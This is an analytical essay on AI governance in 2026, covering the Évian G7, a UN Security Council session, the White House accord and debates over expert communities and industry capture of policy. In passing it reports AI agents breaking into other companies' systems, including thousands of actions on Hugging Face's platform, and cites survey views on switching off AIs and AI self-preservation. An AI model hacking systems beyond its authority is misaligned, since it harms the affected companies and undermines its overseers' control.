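Kirton, who studies the G7 at the University of Toronto, counts Évian as the second summit in the group's 52 years at which leaders held a formal session with private companies. The first was at Deauville in 2011, when the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, brought in internet executives, including Eric Schmidt of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. Sarkozy wanted governments to have more say over the internet, and the executives mostly wanted them to hold back. Zuckerberg argued that week that governments couldn't keep the parts of the internet they liked and control the rest. Fifteen years later, at Évian, the AI executives asked for standards, but the president with the most power over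 their companies was reluctant to set any.

### The Security Council

Bengio spoke at the UN Security Council on 23 September. France held the Council's presidency that month and scheduled the session for the week when world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Stanciuc noted that the Council had never before held a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that France planned for Bengio to speak first, followed by Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue. Delangue, who spoke over a bad remote connection, runs Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had broken into its platform in July, taking about 17,600 actions over five days by the company's own count.

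No testing institute briefed the Security Council. The big powers sent foreign ministers, an ambassador and a science adviser, so someone still had to relay the warnings to most heads of government.

Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman repeated his message from Évian in a more democratic form, saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

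Bengio agreed with them about the danger but not about who was to blame. The companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, he said, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected their claim that competition forces them to hurry: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He was right that a company can stop, and OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model five days later. But a company that slows down alone may only fall behind its rivals, which is the companies' reason for wanting governments to act. That risk is a good reason for rules, but it doesn't excuse any company for waiting for them before it slows down.

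He also responded to the suspicion that the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, saying that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. That is a good answer about what happened in July, because METR had investigated the break-in and the company that was broken into had its own records, but it is a weaker answer about the future. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", but two days earlier the UN panel he co-chairs had published a brief that gave no date or probability for a severe loss of control.

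Governments mostly responded with positions they already held. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the technology leaders were admitting they couldn't be left to prevent disaster, and "We cannot ignore them because they are right." The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and wanted international regulation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and warned against cliques and "digital hegemony". He recommended open models, an area in which Chinese companies are strong.

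Miliband treated the executives' alarm as confirmation of the danger. It is some evidence, since people don't usually call their own product a threat to humanity, but Bengio's appeal to the documented incidents was stronger because it didn't depend on anyone's motives. The executives' alarm did not change their own government's position. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. As a permanent member, the United States can veto a Council resolution, so Altman and Amodei were asking the Council for something their own president had already refused and could block.

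### The split among the company chiefs

Earlier in September, Amodei had called on the leading companies to slow down. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Altman and Elon Musk also wanted to let safety measures catch up, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Zuckerberg played down fears of runaway AI. Zuckerberg argued against a collective slowdown, saying that "every lab has the responsibility and incentive" to go only as fast as it safely can.

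In mid-September, before the White House lunch, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and compared the warnings to his impeachments, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who helped to arrange the lunch, opposed any moratorium on the grounds that America would lose its edge over China. The day before the lunch, he called the fears a Chinese psychological operation. Amodei could have argued otherwise in private when he had dinner with Trump two days before the lunch, but there is no public account of what he said.

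In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and voters in both parties were also angry about new data centres. Despite bad news that weekend about AI agents getting into other people's systems, Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the visiting executives to be "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded".

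### The accord

Trump had lunch with the executives on 29 September. That morning, Rugaber and colleagues reported, he publicly promised never to "stifle" a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution. He had therefore ruled out most of what Amodei wanted before the lunch began.

Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left. The other guests included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman did not attend and spent the day at OpenAI's developer conference. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Johnson also attended. No published account names an independent scientist or anyone from CAISI.

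Afterwards Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text and a page of signatures. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day.) Trump signed it with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Nadella and Bezos did not sign, although Microsoft and Amazon had both joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

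1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber-attacks and on biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

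The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He also compared it to a constitution (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

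The four layers closely resemble the way large listed companies control their accounts, with managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. That system has caught a good deal of fraud, but it relies on things the accord lacks: published standards for accountants, a public board that inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and possible prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The AI auditor also has a narrow job, which is to say whether a company's controls work, so a company could set itself weak controls and pass.

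The accord is weaker than Biden's 2023 commitments in one respect. Companies then promised to share what they learned about risks with governments and to publish their models' abilities and limits, whereas under the accord the reports go to a company's own directors. The earlier commitments, however, did not provide for an outside auditor to examine how a company runs its safety work or a director assigned to ask about it.

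Outside academics quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) gave the accord a mixed reception. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced innovation with regulation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed to a loophole over who counts as an independent auditor. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a strict definition, but she is right about the loophole, because a company that can choose any auditor will be tempted to choose a lenient one.

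### Dates, two months later

The accord contained no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies agreed some with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. All four trained as lawyers. Kratsios also attended. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

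This is more than many voluntary promises ever get, and the dates are close enough for anyone to notice if a company misses them. But the order is odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit. If a company uses all the time it has, its directors will be reviewing controls that took effect that week. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

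The auditors' task has also become less clear. Under the accord they assess whether controls work, but in the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire them "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety requires access to the model and people who can test it, which is much closer to METR's work than to an accounting firm's.

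### When the company chiefs disagree

Haas expected politics to decide when experts split into camps, as it did here. Trump, who had called the danger a hoax and promised not to stifle AI, asked a divided group for a text that everyone could sign. That text couldn't go much further than the most reluctant signatory would accept. Amodei wanted a slowdown, but the accord lets each company set its own pace, as Zuckerberg wanted. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, still advising Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

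A leader in this position could do better by breaking the disagreement into parts. The actions of OpenAI's agents in July are on record, and none of the chiefs seems to have disputed them. Whether and when models might permanently escape human control is a forecast, so a leader can ask each chief for a probability and a date and write them down. Zuckerberg claims that companies will slow down when they need to, which a leader can check against their past behaviour. OpenAI had just halted a rollout over safety concerns, but on the day of the lunch the New York Times reported that its executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The incentive Zuckerberg described evidently existed but wasn't enough to make OpenAI act on those earlier warnings.

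The chiefs' interests are only a partial guide to whose argument a leader should trust. Huang sells chips to nearly all the other chiefs' companies and would lose from any slowdown, so his reassurance should carry less weight. A slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead, which gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want one and a company that is trying to catch up, such as Meta, a selfish reason to refuse. But Musk asked for more time even though his company was also trying to catch up, which a leader who looked only at who stood to gain would not have expected.

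The simplest remedy would have been to invite one more person who could assess the guests' claims. CAISI had worked on Fable 5's safeguards in June, METR had investigated the July break-in, and the UN panel had published its brief the week before the lunch. Any of them could have told Trump which claims were supported by evidence.

### Two readings of the warnings

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). There is a lot of evidence for this. The company chiefs say they drafted the accord's principles themselves. The accord is not binding, and some of its steps are things the companies were already doing or had already promised. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI,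 had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with Trump. A company also risks little by asking the Security Council for global rules that its own government will veto.

On the other reading, the executives were disclosing a danger against their own interests. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its public share sale warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, and the same document described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" is stronger evidence, although OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The halted rollout is the strongest evidence, since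 a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release.

The first reading also fits the outcome poorly. If Amodei and Altman were warning of the danger so that they could write the rules, they did badly, because they had asked for common testing standards backed by governments and came away with a promise to hire auditors. The accord was much closer to the position of Zuckerberg and Huang, who had played the danger down. The people who wrote their own rules in September therefore included some who had given no warning, and they may have been happier with the result than those who had.

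## Do AI risk experts form an epistemic community, and has industry captured their advice?

The company chiefs who signed the White House accord in September disagreed about how dangerous their products are, and the researchers who build and study AI disagree at least as much. The researchers who worry most about catastrophe are a smaller and more united group, and several of the advisers who reached Sunak and Biden came from it. Scholars have surveyed and interviewed people in both groups and counted AI companies' meetings with officials. Their results bear on whether the smaller group is an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and on how far the companies have shaped the advice governments get.

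### A community inside a profession

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies Haas's theory of epistemic communities to everyone who builds AI, studies it or campaigns about it. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was partly describing his own colleagues. Between 2013 and 2019, members of this community helped get autonomous weapons onto the agenda of international arms talks, and 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then chose not to renew.

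Belfield checked the group against the conditions for influence that Cross collected and found them mostly favourable. He expected its window of influence to shrink as the subject became less new and more political. He also wondered whether a larger profession, whose members hadn't all been to the same small conferences, would hold together. The larger profession didn't hold together. By 2023, people from OpenAI and the Algorithmic Justice League, both on his list of organisations the community had founded, were telling leaders to worry about quite different things.

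In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe a narrower group they call the "AI safety epistemic community". It grew out of effective altruism and the study of existential risk. Its members make and share knowledge through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper gives the example of an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, starts following the forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger. Later the student realises that the same community is influencing journalists and policymakers. Cross thought that selection, training and frequent informal contact hold expert groups together, and this one has plenty of all three.

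Haas's first requirement, a shared moral reason to act, is easy to establish for people who choose their careers in order to prevent human extinction. Shared causal beliefs are harder to establish. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. He found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages:

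| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

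The fourth row is surprising because safety researchers, who are known for arguing that advanced AI will try to preserve itself, agreed with this only slightly more than everyone else did. They differed far more from the others on whether people could switch such a system off and whether today's methods lead to AGI. A leader who wants to understand the dispute would do better to ask about those two points than about self-preservation.

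The numbers are weak evidence, though. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, so their averages come from ten people at most, and most of them had been through the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

Field also tested whether respondents knew basic AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. His abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it. But in his table, 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name, so at least 37 per cent knew something about it, and the abstract's figure can't be right as worded. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers should explain them better. That may help, but worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are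 already worried have more reason to read about them.

The group does worst on Haas's third requirement, shared standards for judging evidence. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Nine stated their limits, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie rated the papers alone, but the upper bound of the 95 per cent interval for the share of such papers with independent checking is still only 28 per cent.

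Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. They could still count as an epistemic community under Haas's definition, which lets a community set its own standards. But a minister can't easily tell whether those standards are demanding or lax.

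The group's policy aim also looks less united from the inside. A reader of *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a write-up of 17 interviews, noticed that half of the experts' complaints about their own field were that it should be less extreme and stop calling for a pause, while the other half were that it should be more independent of the leading AI companies. For a shared policy aim, Haas requires only a common set of problems, which these experts have. The arms controllers also had factions, but they agreed on a treaty to seek.

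### The rest of the profession

Haas did not consider economists as a whole an epistemic community, and AI researchers as a whole aren't one either. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. They believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk was named by 3 per cent, fewer than named hype.

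The paper presents this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. The finding is weaker support for that than it seems, because respondents could name only one worry. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 per cent chance and regards AI-assisted fraud as certain might reasonably name the fraud. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, which many safety researchers would count as the same worry as extinction or close to it.

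The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term future of AI, asked for probabilities instead, and 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers it contacted replied. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for one question, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Before the public event, held at Harvard, the organisers put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience, whose mean answer was 50.5 per cent. People who attend an event about extinction are evidently not representative of any wider group, and the same is true, to a lesser degree, of people who answer surveys.

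In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said that AI Impacts had left the main conferences on AI and ethics out of its survey. She had not replied to her own invitation, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the question itself, because it treats researchers as if they could see the future. Their own survey had a response rate of about 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts, so neither team knows much about the people who did not respond.

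An adviser could truthfully tell a prime minister that 3 per cent of AI researchers worry most about extinction, that the typical researcher gives it a 5 per cent chance, or that 77 per cent of Field's respondents think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These findings are compatible, but each would leave a very different impression. Many AI researchers accept that a catastrophe is possible, but few consider it their main concern, and Sunak's government hired from those few.

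Security specialists seem to see the risk of an AI catastrophe much as the researchers do. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more. Half of the AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to a much worse outcome, though the two questions may not cover the same period.

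AI researchers are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an official survey. A leader who consulted a representative panel of AI researchers would still hear a more optimistic view than voters hold. The researchers answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

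### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei (a fellow at the RAND Corporation), Ezell and two colleagues, draws on interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Under its definition, a policy results from regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it.

They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a congressional staffer and a former one, and the rest came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways in which companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

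- Agenda-setting, in 15 interviews, means influencing which problems officials think about. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in AI-made text and images as the height of ethics, while police and military uses get little attention.
- Advocacy, in 13, is ordinary lobbying, including private meetings and dinners. One expert said that elected officials more or less have to see lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub.
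- Academic capture, in 10, works through universities' need for companies' money and computing power. The same ethics researcher once asked a circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had.
- Information management, in 9, means choosing what to reveal. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, at a time when other developers still published such details.

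Seven interviews covered status, such as an elected official wanting to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". This supports the part of James Kwak's theory of cultural capture that concerns admiration. Some interviewees also described lobbyists and executives using personal relationships, another channel in Kwak's theory. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thinks financial regulators did with the firms they oversaw.

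These counts show what informed outsiders believed, not how much any method achieved, and the list Wei showed them may have prompted some of their answers. Most of the interviewees thought industry had not captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them, an economist, thought legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness, so they would have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

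Researchers who warn of catastrophe face some of the same pressures, because they need the companies' models for their research and often depend on the companies for jobs. But they also have influence over the companies. Belfield pointed out that companies were competing for a small number of skilled people, and quoted Demis Hassabis telling researchers to "vote with their feet". Some of OpenAI's staff did this when they left to found Anthropic.

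### What the logs count

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023, 77 per cent were with AI companies. British departments also publish lists of ministers' meetings, but they usually describe the subject in only a few words.

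The share of company seats on advisory bodies depends on who sets the membership rules. Company heads held 13 of the 22 seats on Biden's AI safety board. Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), from an openly opinionated campaign group, counts 12 executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments among the 13 members of Trump's science council. The EU's scientific panel has no employees of AI providers because EU regulation bars them.

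These figures show that industry has far more access than anyone else, which probably makes some difference, but they are poor evidence of influence. Meeting logs don't show what anyone asked for or whether the official changed course afterwards. Officials also choose many of their visitors, so a minister who already wants light regulation will meet a lot of companies, and the log will look the same as if they had persuaded him. Lobbyists may also be busiest when they are losing. Companies had three-quarters of the registered meetings in Brussels in 2023, yet the EU still put legal duties on general-purpose models that many of those companies had fought.

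The companies did get something from that law, though this is easier to see in the law's text than in the register. Wei's interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. The final law excuses openly released models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. That is much closer to evidence of influence, because one can compare what a company wanted with what it got. But the French government had its own reasons for wanting to protect a French company.

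The counts also miss the most valuable access, such as David Sacks's calls to Trump in May 2026, which would not appear in any lobbying register. Finally, they treat "industry" as one interest, so a meeting with Anthropic about tightening rules and a meeting with Andreessen Horowitz about abolishing them are both recorded as meetings with industry.

### Donors' money

Foundations worried about catastrophic risk have also funded a good deal of advice, including most of the budget of Ben Buchanan's former think tank and $16 million of RAND's work. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Later that year it reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for other congressional staff who worked on AI. An objection to either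 arrangement presumably applies to the other.

A foundation could also use most of the methods on Wei's list. One interviewee observed that a company doesn't need to change anyone's mind, because it can fund people who already sincerely agree with it. Donors can do the same. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only companies. That limit is relevant because RAND, where Wei worked, was receiving money from Open Philanthropy at the time.

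The usual defence of the donors is that the state had hardly any expertise of its own. Ian Hogarth found only one machine learning researcher in Britain's technology department, and the American testing institute ran on leftover funds. An academic told Wei that some government jobs have no budget unless an outsider pays. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding that doesn't come from industry, which is largely what the donors supplied. Open Philanthropy also disclosed its grants, so critics could total them.

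I find no good answer, however, to the complaint about which experts the money bought.

The money was declared, but it wasn't neutral, because it went mainly to people who prioritise catastrophic risks. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, such people were a small minority of the profession. An official surrounded by these fellows could easily assume that most experts shared their priorities. Experts on labour or discrimination had no donor of similar size funding positions for them in Washington. The foundation's main funder also had a commercial interest in AI, having invested early in Anthropic.

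The field's dependence on donors has since fallen. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, the field had relied on one donor, but government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups, and unlike a foundation they expect a return. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues describe an earlier test of donors' influence. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made grants across the field in 2022 and collapsed with his company the same year. The community carried on, which suggests that its members hadn't simply been saying what he paid them to say, although other donors remained.

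### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a rush of state laws. Anthropic had recently endorsed one of them, California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

There is a reasonable case that industry has captured expert advice. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic, for example, was already publishing safety plans. Other interviewees saw such voluntary policies as a way to set the agenda for regulation.

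But SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping rivals out, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That group includes Anthropic but not the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

Much of the industry was also lobbying against regulation. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI wrote in favour of overriding state AI rules shortly before Trump signed an order against them in December 2025, and that Bloomberg found Andreessen Horowitz had influenced the order's contents. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's chief lobbyist advised on, spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate who favoured regulation, in a New York primary. A congressional staffer told Wei that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. None of this clears Anthropic, which Sacks had accused by name, but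 it is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that AI companies frighten politicians in order to be regulated.

Wei's definition also applies to both sides. If companies persuade a president to block state laws that would have protected the public, that is capture, just as a licence that protects incumbents is. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, uses its title as the name for the tactic of alleging capture to defeat regulation. Sacks is an investor who, according to the Revolving Door Project, stood to gain greatly from deregulation, so his claim needs checking as much as Anthropic's warnings do.

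The claim about fear is easier to check. UK AISI's tests in April 2026 supported much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, so at least that warning had some basis. If Anthropic was frightening officials to win a friendly regulator, the plan went badly, because eight months after Sacks's post the Commerce Department forced the company's two best models offline. More likely, Anthropic's leaders believed most of what they said and also knew that some of the rules they wanted would suit them.
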